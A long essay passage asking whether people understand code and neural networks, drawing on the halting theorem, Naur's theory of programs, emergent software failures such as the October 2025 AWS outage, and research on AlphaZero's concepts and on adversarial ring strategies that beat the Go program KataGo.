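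Turing's result, now known as the halting theorem, has a short proof. Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any given program halts on any given input. Then another program, D, could take the text of a program and use H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D halts. When D is run on its own text, it therefore halts if H outputs that it doesn't, and runs forever if H outputs that it halts. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

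In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs, such as sorting every list correctly. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property, because that procedure could also be used to solve the halting problem. For example, to find out whether a program P halts, one could write a new program that first runs P and then sorts whatever list it was given. The new program sorts lists correctly if and only if P halts, so a procedure that could always recognize sorting programs could also determine whether P halts.

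These theorems rule out only a single method that works for all programs. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains the halting theorem as meaning that any method that works for some programs will fail for others. Neither theorem prevents a person from understanding a given program or proving that a particular sorting routine always works. The five-state proof, for example, settles all 181 million machines with a collection of deciders and thirteen separate arguments, although no general method exists. Rice's theorem also does not apply to questions about a program's text or its first thousand steps, which anyone can answer by reading or running the program.

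Logicians have built a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can prove this using ZF alone. Blanchard and colleagues also mention a version with 432 states that had not yet been verified. A person can still know exactly what such a machine is doing and why, because people built it to carry out this search.

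### Programs that people wouldn't write

A defender of Ierusalem and Senin could reply that these programs are rare exceptions. The champion is by definition the most extreme of millions of machines, and Blanchard and colleagues call such programs "non-human-engineered algorithms" and compare them to deep-sea life. Even among five-state machines, only 13 in 181 million needed individual proofs. People who write software for others to maintain name its parts, give them separate purposes and avoid tricks they can't follow themselves. They would not accept the champion's table without an explanation of what each state does.

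This seems to explain correctly why everyday code is easier to understand than a busy beaver. But it changes the claim, because it attributes the lack of surprises to the programmers' care, and code can be produced without that care. People who want to know whether they understand a program would then have to ask how it was produced, as well as whether they can read it.

Knowing the purpose of every part of a program doesn't guarantee that people can foresee its behaviour either. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it since 1742. A programmer can write a few lines that check these even numbers in turn and halt at the first that is not the sum of two primes. A Turing machine with 25 states does the same, and its builders have verified the construction in Lean. Every part of the program has an obvious purpose,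 and a student could explain how it works and repair it if it broke, but nobody knows whether it halts. People understand the program by almost every test except foresight, which would require settling the conjecture.

The defender can limit the claim to hindsight, which was always the more plausible reading, but even then the code needs another level of description. Once the champion has halted, a reader can trace each of its 47,176,870 steps to an entry in the table and still not know why it stopped. A satisfying answer is that the row had reached 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This answer requires the arithmetic rule, which somebody had to discover.

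### Is length the problem?

A program's length therefore doesn't determine how hard its behaviour is to foresee. Short programs can be extremely hard to predict, but anyone with a telephone directory can predict the output of a 100,000-line program in which each line prints one name from the directory.

A program's length somewhat affects how hard its behaviour is to foresee, because very short programs are limited in what they can do. A two-symbol Turing machine with four states, started on a blank tape, either halts within 107 steps or never halts, so a patient person could check by hand whether it halts. With five states the limit is about 47 million steps, which takes a computer to check, and with six states researchers have found problems that they may never solve. The limit grows faster than any function a program can compute, so beyond the smallest machines, a program's shortness does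 little to make its behaviour predictable.

If understanding needs a compact description, as Lillicrap and Kording held, the champion suggests that compactness alone is not enough. The arithmetic rule has three cases and the table has ten entries, so the rule is only slightly shorter. It is more useful mainly because one line of it can replace 30 million steps, and because it shows what the sweeping, erasing and filling accomplish.

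## Large software systems written by people

Ierusalem and Senin's claims about code should hold for software that people write for others to maintain, if they hold anywhere. The two most relevant claims here are that people know all the levels of code and that programmers can always describe how a mistake affects everything else.

### The theory of a program

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the text of a program is a secondary product, and that the main thing programmers build is a theory of how the program handles some part of the world. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For a program, this means being able to:

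- say which part of the world each part of the program deals with;
- explain why each part is the way it is;
- see how best to change the program when the world changes.

If a line in a payroll program rounds everyone's tax down to a whole pound, anyone who reads it knows what it does, but not whether the law requires the rounding or a programmer chose it because the payslips had no room for pence. The reason matters if someone claims the missing pence.

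In Naur's first case, group A had written a compiler that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group B had the full annotated text, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of its major proposals for adding the new features ignored facilities already built into the compiler and instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

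Group B finished its compiler with group A's help. Other programmers later took it over without any guidance from group A. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

The second case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for years, since its design. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and the annotated program text, and couldn't think of other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but regularly ran into difficulties that the fault-finders could easily clear up.

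These are two anecdotes with no comparison group. The compiler case is also weaker than it looks because the documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, so the knowledge was partly written down and group B might have absorbed it with more time. But the case shows that motivated professionals can have a program's full source code, along with a commentary, and still not see which changes fit its design.

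Naur went further and claimed that nobody could re-establish a program's theory merely from its text and documentation. He called a program dead once the team that had its theory broke up, even if computers went on running it. His claim seems too strong, because people worked out the busy beaver champion's arithmetic rule from its table even though it never had an author with a theory of it. Naur also allowed that a new team might arrive at a theory different from the original. But a new team can't reliably recover why the programmers made their choices, because several different reasons could have led to the same line of code.

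### How developers grasp a whole system

Most research on how people understand code uses short extracts. In *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson instead asked what it means to understand a whole system. They interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects and managers for about an hour each, analysed the transcripts independently, and then compared their findings. To check the resulting model, they surveyed 56 professionals with a median of 15 years' experience.

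Almost all of the interviewees distinguished at least two levels of comprehension. A developer with black-box comprehension knows what a component does and how to use it, and one with white-box comprehension also knows how it works inside. One interviewee thought a person could know every possible state of a single function but would be unlikely to know a million-line system that well, and would have to rely on abstractions.

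Some important knowledge isn't in the code. Levy and Feitelson call it "unboxable", and it includes the assumptions behind a design, the business the system serves, and much about concurrency (several parts of a program running at the same time). One manager said that developers often can't tell from a function alone whether it can safely run alongside others, and need documentation. Another developer told them that there were parts of the code "that nobody knows very well today". He said people could still fix bugs in those parts, but nobody understood the philosophy behind them.

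That remark is a problem for the claim that people know all the levels of code, even if the claim only requires somebody to know each level, rather than one person to know them all. The organisation in this example had the complete source code but had lost part of the understanding.

Developers also try not to understand more than they need. They use well-known libraries without reading them, and rely on automatic tests to show whether a change has broken something. One interviewee called such tests an "automation of understanding", though others did not recommend working this way. Rapid change also limits what developers understand, since 50 colleagues may be altering a system while one developer studies it.

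When developers do need to understand a system, they typically start with an overview and then take on a small task, such as fixing a bug, and repeat this until they understand how the parts make up the whole. Levy and Feitelson cite a developer who studied a system of 500,000 lines and found that about 25,000 were critical to understanding it. This gives some support to Lillicrap and Kording's emphasis on compactness, although 25,000 lines is still about 500 pages.

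The sample was small, the survey spread through personal contacts, and 81% of the respondents were from Israel. The study recorded what developers think understanding is, but did not test how well they could predict or explain their systems. Even so, it fits Naur's cases well. Experienced people describe their knowledge of large systems as partial, and say the program text alone does not provide it.

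### Parts that work and a whole that doesn't

Programmers cope with this by dividing a system into components that they can understand separately. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes a common way for this approach to go wrong, with telephones as the standard example. When your line is busy, call waiting alerts you to a second caller, while call forwarding can send that caller to another number. Each feature works when engineers test it alone, but if a customer has both and a second call arrives, both features apply to that call and neither specification determines what should happen.

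In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul proposed a research programme on such failures. He defined emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody can predict by analysing a system at any level simpler than the whole. One of his examples is Ethernet capture, in which one computer takes over a cable that several should share.

On early Ethernet networks, if two computers began sending at the same moment, their messages collided and both computers stopped sending. Each then waited for a random number of short time slots before trying again. The computer chose 0 or 1 slots after a message's first collision, 0 to 3 after the second, and 0 to 7 after the third. Once the message got through, the collision count went back to zero for the next one. This is a sensible way to make computers back off when the cable is busy.

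Now suppose computers A and B both have many messages to send. They collide, and A happens to choose the shorter wait and sends its message. When it finishes, both try again and collide. This is the first collision for A's new message, so A chooses from 0 and 1. It is the second for B's old message, so B chooses from 0 to 3. Of the eight equally likely combinations, A goes first in five, B goes first in one, and they collide again in two. If A wins again, A has 13 chances in 16 of going first in the next round, and B has one. Each loss makes B's next loss more likely, so A can keep using the cable until it has nothing left to send. *Papers and Reports*, a collection of material on Ethernet, describes the bias as a short-term effect on heavily loaded networks.

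Network routers, the machines that pass traffic across a network, are another example. Each router regularly sends its neighbours an update about the routes it knows. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* used simulations and analysis to study how the updates of many independent routers can become synchronized, even though one might expect them to be spread out in time.

Suppose each router waits 120 seconds before sending its next update, and takes 0.1 seconds to prepare or read one. If router B's timer runs out while it is still reading an update from A, B starts preparing its own, which A then has to read. Each now has 0.2 seconds of work. If routers restart their timers only when all this work is done, A and B restart at the same moment and send their updates together from then on. The pair takes 120.2 seconds per round, while a router on its own takes 120.1, so the pair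 sends slightly later each round relative to the others until it coincides with another router, which joins the group. Random variation in the timers tends to split groups up. In general, adding a single router is enough to turn completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic.

Mogul's examples are alike in that neither effect can be predicted by studying one component at a time, whether a computer or a router. But his definition requires more than that and, taken literally, seems to exclude both examples. The argument about Ethernet needed only two computers and a little arithmetic, and a simplified model was enough for the routers. Both analyses are much simpler than a real network with all its traffic.

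### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, the database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies. The failure spread widely because many of Amazon's other services depend on DynamoDB. Amazon published an account of the cause a few days later.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which works like an address book. The machines behind the name change constantly, so Amazon had automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan of which addresses to list, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. There were three so that the updates would continue if one failed. The outage then developed as follows:

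1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which was true, and began to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
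4. The second Enactor, having finished, started a routine clean-up that deleted plans much older than its own. One of these was the old plan that had just come into force.
5. The deletion removed every address from the main entry. It also left the system in an inconsistent state, which prevented any Enactor from applying another plan.

Engineers had to repair the entry by hand, and DynamoDB was unreachable for almost three hours. Programmers call this kind of fault a race, because the result depends on which process reaches a certain point first. The check, the spare Enactors and the clean-up all had good reasons, and the sequence did no harm as long as delays were short.

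The outage had a second stage. Amazon's service for renting virtual servers holds a lease on each physical machine, and it could not renew the leases without DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, there were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, which created more work. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for recovering from this state. They eventually restored the service by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines that managed the leases.

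Engineers had known about similar collapses for decades. *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-driven Kernel* (Mogul and Ramakrishnan, 1995) describes computers that spend all their time noting the arrival of new network messages and have none left for other work. Suppose noting a message takes 60 microseconds and processing it takes 140 more. The computer can handle 5,000 messages a second. If 10,000 arrive each second, noting them takes 0.6 seconds, which leaves time to process about 2,900. At about 16,700 arrivals a second, it processes none. Knowing the general pattern evidently did not let engineers foresee every system in which it could occur.

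The number of possible orders of events helps explain why. Two processes with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such processes in more than five trillion. Most of these orders are harmless, and testers will see only a tiny fraction of them. A 2013 keynote from NIST, the American standards institute, lists this explosion in the number of states among the reasons large information systems are hard to predict.

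### When the hardware doesn't keep its side

Programmers can ignore circuits only because engineers design each level to be independent of the one below, and this independence sometimes fails. LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a case from an experimental network called Autonet, whose machines were connected in a tree. A message for everyone travelled up to the root, which sent it down every branch. If a cable had a loose end, the signal bounced off that end and travelled back up. The next machine could not tell the echo from a new message, so it passed the echo up to the root, which sent it down again. This repeated as fast as the network could carry the message. The software followed its rules at every step, and those rules worked on a network without echoes.

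Processors can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. According to a paper summarised on Google Research's profile page *Jeffrey C Mogul*, a few processor cores in large fleets occasionally compute wrong results despite having passed the manufacturer's tests. Often the wrong result is the only symptom. Small changes to the code can make a core much more or less reliable, even if a programmer would consider the two versions equivalent.

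In a fault called Rowhammer, a program can change memory it never writes to. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of cells that are very close together. If a program accesses one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, which may belong to another program. In 2015, security researchers at Google used this to take control of a computer. Someone who knew only the source code and the instruction set would have no reason to expect that accessing one address could change the contents of another.

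Ierusalem and Senin could reasonably call these hardware faults rather than surprises in code if they claimed only that the language and the instructions fit together. But they say that people know all of code's levels, which include the circuits that run it. A reader of the program has to trust that these circuits work as specified.

### Emergent or only unexpected?

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby says such failures are probably just unexpected, not emergent. He thinks they all result from ignorance. Engineers may not know everything a component can do, every way components can interact, or every requirement they will turn out to care about.

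His argument also applies to systems with mathematically proven properties. Suppose engineers prove that components A and B together guarantee a property P, and that A and C together guarantee Q. The system can still violate P when all three run together, because C may interfere with A and B in a way nobody considered. The Amazon outage fits this description quite well. The Planner and the Enactors kept the address book up to date, and the clean-up removed old plans, but with a long enough delay the clean-up could empty the address book.

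A system can also meet every requirement that engineers have proved it meets, yet fail one they never wrote down. Rushby points out that stating such a requirement may take terms that describe the whole system. For example, fairness can mean that several computers get equal use of a cable, which has no meaning for one computer alone.

Students on a course at Brown University raised a blunter objection to Mogul's paper. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, argued that ants and drivers act without knowing about the whole, whereas software generally has an author with a global view. Behaviour that the author fails to predict therefore looks much like an ordinary bug. His classmate James Tavares reacted similarly to many of the examples, but noted that Mogul had warned against denying that a behaviour is emergent merely because one can explain it.

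The objection works well against the example of the outage. Acting on a check that may be out of date is a familiar mistake, and someone who had thought about two Enactors and a long delay could have found it without running anything, so the outage was not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition. However, Gomez's premise about the author's global view doesn't fit the systems that Levy and Feitelson's interviewees described, which no one person understood in detail.

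In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues call a phenomenon emergent if explaining it takes concepts that don't apply to the parts in isolation, whether or not it is surprising. Their example is a deadlock in a seat reservation system. One type of process reserves access to the payment records and then the seats, while another type reserves them in the opposite order. Either type works flawlessly alone. But if one process holds the payment records and waits for the seats while another holds the seats and waits for the payment records, both wait forever.

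Kopetz and colleagues consider deadlock fully explainable but unpredictable even in theory, because physics does not determine in advance which of two exactly simultaneous requests succeeds first. That is true of any particular occasion, but engineers can foresee that a deadlock is possible and prevent it by making every process reserve resources in the same order. A deadlock is therefore emergent in Kopetz and colleagues' sense even for an engineer who fully expects it, but not in Ierusalem and Senin's.

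### Does it help that someone found the cause?

People explained almost all of these failures afterwards. Amazon's account is about as good as such explanations get, since a reader can follow the five steps and see why the address disappeared and which changes would have prevented it. Ierusalem and Senin could say the failures support their view, because in each case someone could describe the mistake and its effects.

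Even in software systems, people cannot always explain a failure after it happens. Kopetz and colleagues considered the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 explainable in principle, but nobody had explained it in practice when they wrote. With silent processor errors, people may not know that there is anything to explain. And when every component meets its specification, as with call waiting and call forwarding, there may be no faulty line of code, because the mistake is that nobody specified how the two components should work together.

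The claim about mistakes is also stronger than it first appears. Describing how a mistake affects *everything else* would have included its effects on the leases. Amazon's engineers had no prepared procedure for dealing with those effects, and could describe them fully only after they had happened. This supports a more modest claim, that people can usually trace a failure in code to its cause if they have enough records of what happened.

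A software system would have no emergent behavior only if its engineers could predict what it does, and explaining an outage afterwards doesn't show that anyone expected it. The more modest claim, that engineers can trace and repair failures after they occur, may still be enough to distinguish code from trained networks, as long as this is harder to do for a network.

Even this hindsight depends on the kind of knowledge Naur described. Engineers could recognise the out-of-date check as a mistake because they knew what it was for. A team that inherits a program after everyone who knew its design has left can still follow every step, but may not be able to tell which are wrong. The program is then somewhat like a list of weights, although someone once knew what its parts were for and may have left notes.

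## Chess and Go programs, and the 2026 dispute over known mechanism

No one wrote the weights of a trained network knowing what they were for, and researchers often say that they don't understand how such networks work. In May 2026, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel of Radboud University in the Netherlands rejected this view in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. They argue that people do understand these networks, because people designed and built them.

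Chess and Go programs are a good test of this view because the rules are short and exact, everyone agrees on who won, and a person who understands a program better should be able to beat it more often or repair it more reliably.

### The case that designers already understand networks

Guest and colleagues list three things that people know about a network: its structure, its purpose, and the function it is supposed to approximate, meaning which outputs it should give for which inputs. For a Go network, the structure is a stack of layers of units, the purpose is to choose good moves, and the target function may be to predict who will win from a given position.

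Their next argument concerns the individual units, each of which does much the same as logistic regression. This standard statistical method adds up weighted inputs to get a number *z* and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A bank might use it to estimate from a customer's income and debts how likely they are to repay a loan. Statisticians understand the method thoroughly. Guest and colleagues ask what changes when there are hundreds or thousands of such units, and whether understanding one doesn't already imply understanding more than one.

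They also argue that all computational systems, not just networks, sometimes behave in ways that nobody can predict or control, and that experts understand systems such as pendulums and databases anyway. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, swings chaotically, so a tiny difference in how someone releases it soon leads to a very different motion. A physicist who can't predict its position a minute from now still understands how it works. What people don't understand about a network, in their view, is the data stored in it. They compare this to a database, whose owner may know exactly how it works without knowing everything it contains.

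Guest and colleagues say that "understanding" is not a technical term in these discussions, and they suspect that people use the word to sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious.

Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, had defended a similar position on the blog of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Hill called deep learning a "white box" and thought people were puzzled only because they expected to find their own concepts inside it. If a network recognises dogs, there is no reason one of its units should stand for a wet nose. People may not even know which features they use themselves, and might recognise a dog by its gait while believing they recognise it by its fur.

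The unpredictability of networks doesn't prove that nobody understands them. People can understand a program very well without being able to foresee what it will do, as with the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. But people "designed and built" only some parts of networks. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), researchers have no idea how to choose good values for the weights in advance.

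### Playing against an engine whose code you can read

A critic replied to the preprint in June 2026 with the example of a hand-written chess engine with no neural network. Suppose you are going to play it for money and have its source code. You know what the engine is for and can read every line, but you would still search the code for certain facts, such as how many moves ahead it looks. If it looks three moves ahead, you can prepare a threat that takes four moves to appear. If it relies entirely on memorised positions, you can play odd moves until it reaches a position it hasn't memorised, where it will probably blunder. You could also learn these facts from test games, without reading any code.

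These facts belong to Marr's algorithmic level. The critic agrees with Guest and colleagues that people understand a network's purpose and its arithmetic, but places the gap in understanding at this middle level, because many different algorithms can serve the same purpose and each has its own weaknesses. When people train a network to play chess, they don't specify whether it should memorise positions or calculate moves, or how far ahead it should calculate.

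The example probably understates the difficulty with networks. In a hand-written engine, the search depth is often a single number with a descriptive name that the programmer can locate. No comparable line in a network's training code or list of weights shows how far the network looks ahead, or whether it looks ahead at all.

The example also doesn't answer the argument about logistic regression, which needs a separate reply. Suppose the output should be high when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and low when neither or both are. Logistic regression can't do this with any weights. If the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant is *b*, the weighted sums are:

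- *b* when both inputs are 0;
- *w*₁ + *b* or *w*₂ + *b* when one of them is 1;
- *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* when both are 1.

The first and last of these four sums add up to the same total as the middle two, so they can't both be low while the middle two are both high. Three connected units can solve the problem easily. One responds if at least one input is 1, another responds only if both are, and the third responds if the first does and the second doesn't.

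Someone who knew only the formula for a single unit would not know that these three units detect "one but not both", because that depends on how they are connected. Guest and colleagues could fairly answer that anyone who sees the three units and their weights can work it out in a minute. Their argument then holds only if people can still do this, at least in outline, for larger networks. ARC's researchers knew the formula for every unit in a network of 432 weights and still couldn't fully explain what the network did, which suggests that this soon stops being possible in practice.

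### What a network could compute

The critic also disputes the preprint's claim that networks "can only but provide correlations". Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any reasonably well-behaved function as closely as one likes, and that some kinds of network are Turing complete when they run in a loop with enough memory, meaning they can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. A network could therefore, in principle, contain a sorting routine or a procedure for calculating chess moves.

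But these theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that any network in use contains such a procedure. Similarly, someone can know that Python can express any algorithm and still know nothing about what a particular payroll program does.

Turing completeness is even less informative about the networks that play Go. Such a network takes in a position, does a fixed number of layers of arithmetic, and stops. The loop in a Go program is usually the search through possible moves, which people wrote as ordinary code. So the whole program's ability to look many moves ahead doesn't show that the network has learned to do so.

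The critic accepts much of this, and considers it an open question whether training reaches more than a small part of what networks could compute in theory. The theorems still show that a system can do far more than simple statistics even if each part does only that, so the simplicity of the parts can't settle what the whole is doing, and someone has to examine trained networks to find out.

### Is it only the data?

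Guest and colleagues compare networks to databases, which suggests that a network's method is known and only its contents are unfamiliar. The critic thinks the method and the contents can't be separated, because a network that learns from more games than it can store has to compress them, and there are many ways to do that.

A network might evaluate a chess position by adding 3 points for each knight, 5 for each rook, and so on. One could call this a heavily compressed version of the games in its training data, in which all positions with the same pieces look alike. One could equally call it a rather bad algorithm, since it gives a rook about to be captured the same value as a safe one.

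The critic also imagines a chess database with a hidden feature. If a user asks about a position that isn't stored, the database looks two moves ahead and bases its answer on the positions it finds there. The user can't tell how much of the answer comes from the data and how much from the calculation. An engineer could look up an ordinary database's procedure, because somebody wrote it, but a network's training jointly produced the stored information and the procedure for using it.

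Programs that learn by playing against themselves make the stored-data view harder to defend. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game of shogi from only the rules and the games it played against itself, without any human games. If people fail to understand a network only because they don't understand the part of the world its data came from, it is unclear what they are missing here, since chess consists entirely of rules that people wrote. Guest and colleagues could say that the results of all those games count as data, and that nobody knows them all. That is true, but a person who had read every game would still not know how the network evaluates a new position.

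### How much depends on the word

In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges says that people understand a network's mathematics, training procedure and objective, because otherwise they couldn't have written the code. Guest and colleagues give nearly the same list. Gyges nevertheless concludes that, in most of the ways that matter, we do not understand how networks do what they do. Calling a network "just statistics" is accurate but explains little about any particular network.

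People who accept the same facts thus draw opposite conclusions from them, which suggests that much of the dispute is about what to call "understanding". Someone who knows these facts can train another network of the same kind and describe briefly how such networks learn, but can't use them to explain why a network chose one move over another or to say which weights to change so that it would choose differently. No experiment can settle whether the first two abilities count as understanding.

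Other parts of the dispute are factual. Guest et al. and their critic disagree about whether trained networks do anything beyond finding correlations. They also seem to disagree about how much the missing knowledge of the middle level matters. If it matters as much as the critic believes, people without it should run into problems that knowing the design doesn't help them avoid.

### Looking for chess concepts in AlphaZero

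In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. The concepts included passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can block or capture on their way to the far end of the board; mobility, or how freely the pieces can move; and king safety.

Their main method was the linear probe. For many positions, the researchers recorded the activity of the units in one layer of the network. They also had a value for the concept in each position, since conventional chess engines already included code to calculate many such values. They then searched for a weighted sum of the units' activity that matched these values as closely as possible. If the match was good, the layer contained information about the concept in an easily readable form.

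A probe can match a concept well even when the network has computed nothing relevant to it. The total value of a player's pieces, for example, is a weighted sum of what is on the board, so a probe could find it in the network's input before any processing. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran their probes on the input too. For many concepts, the probes were more accurate inside the network than on the input, which indicates that the network was computing something relevant to those concepts.

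The researchers repeated this for every layer and at many points in training. They also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from human concepts. Early in training, the evaluation depended mainly on the value of the pieces, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. Concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run. The training code doesn't mention king safety or specify when a network should learn about it, so the researchers had to examine the network to discover that king safety became important and when.

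These results count against Hill's claim that the search for human features is misguided. Nobody had given AlphaZero any human games or concepts, yet probes found human concepts in its network. But Hill's warning still has some force, because the probes usually reconstructed the concepts only in part, and researchers can probe only for concepts they have thought of.

Finding a concept in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. Jonas and Kording's brightness "detectors" in the microprocessor weren't directly involved in setting the brightness, and information about king safety might be present in a layer without affecting the move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and say their results are far from a complete understanding of AlphaZero. A person who had memorised all of these results couldn't work out AlphaZero's next move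 from them.

In 2025 Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not already have. They selected positions that illustrated these concepts, and four top grandmasters became better at solving such positions after studying AlphaZero's choices. So some of what the network had learned was simple enough for a person to learn, though the grandmasters learned it from examples rather than from a description of the steps inside the network.

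### The ring that KataGo doesn't see

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Its code, its weights and earlier versions of its network from throughout training are public. The network takes a position and mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A hand-written search then uses these to explore how the game might continue. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move.

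Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for KataGo's weaknesses by training another program to beat it. They allowed themselves to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to use its weights. Their program started with random weights and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Since an untrained program would lose every game against the full KataGo, its first opponent used an early version of the network. Whenever their program was winning often enough, they replaced its opponent with a later version, and then with one that searched more.

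The first program they trained exploited the end of the game. In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in succession. The program reached positions in which KataGo passed too early, while behind under the exact scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the program lost all of its next 1,000 games.

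They trained a second program against this repaired KataGo, and it found a very different weakness. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it. The second program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

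The second program won all 1,000 of its games against the original KataGo playing without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans, the program still won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour even on an expensive home computer, the program won 72% of 50 games. Yet the program is bad at Go, and human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo only because it has learned to produce one kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

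People can use the same strategy. A Go expert on the team studied the program's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

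The player in the critic's example wanted to find this kind of fact in the chess engine. It can be stated in one sentence, and it lets an ordinary strong player beat a superhuman program. Users had been able to inspect KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a player was already carrying out the ring strategy. This seemed to work, since by May 2023 the program that had discovered the strategy lost all 50 of its games against a new KataGo network with only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained their program further against the new networks, it learned a slightly different version of the strategy and won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

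Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They examined later KataGo networks, which had trained on more of these positions. They also trained a KataGo network over nine rounds. In each round, the network learned to beat the latest attacking program, and then a new attacker learned to beat the network. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which is based on attention.

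| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair for the ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with added positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more added positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers in the table all used some version of the ring, with differences in details such as its size and the shape of the group inside it. Humans find all the versions about equally easy to defend against, but networks that had learned to handle one version often failed against the next.

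The repairs helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo had 512 visits, but only 4% when it had 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. Their results go up to May 2024, and later networks may be harder to beat.

The third repair also tested an explanation suggested by KataGo's developer. He thought a convolutional network, with its small filters, might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail for large groups. The guess was sensible, and he knew the network's structure as well as anyone, but the vision transformer had the same weakness, so convolution doesn't seem to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play alone, mainly because many programs trained this way share the weakness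 and they have ruled out convolution.

They also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. An attacker can set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to recapture one, but can't because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position. This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits. KataGo had trained under that rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the forbidden moves. Anyone who read the design would have expected the network to handle such positions correctly.

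### How each side could explain KataGo

Guest and colleagues could say that none of this is mysterious. A model trained on one kind of example may go badly wrong on another, just as a formula fitted to the prices of small flats may be far off for a large house. KataGo learned from games against itself, which presumably contain few large rings in danger. Wang and colleagues knew beforehand that KataGo must have some weaknesses, because nobody can compute perfect play in a game as complex as Go.

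This explanation is reasonable, and people who know how KataGo learned can give it without examining its weights. But it would fit almost any failure. A player couldn't learn from it to build a ring, and the developers couldn't tell from it which repair would work. Their knowledge of the design supported at least two wrong expectations, one about convolution and one about the forbidden moves.

The comparison with pendulums doesn't fit this case well either. A double pendulum is hard to predict because nobody can measure its starting position exactly, whereas the position on a Go board is known exactly. KataGo's mistake is also so regular that a person can learn to cause it in game after game.

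The critic could present KataGo as a large-scale version of the chess engine, with a weakness that can't be seen from its purpose or its arithmetic. But the way Wang and colleagues found the weakness helps the critic less. They didn't need to know KataGo's algorithm, only to train an opponent and watch what it did. The description of the weakness is about KataGo's behaviour, and nobody has worked out the steps by which the network reaches its wrong judgement.

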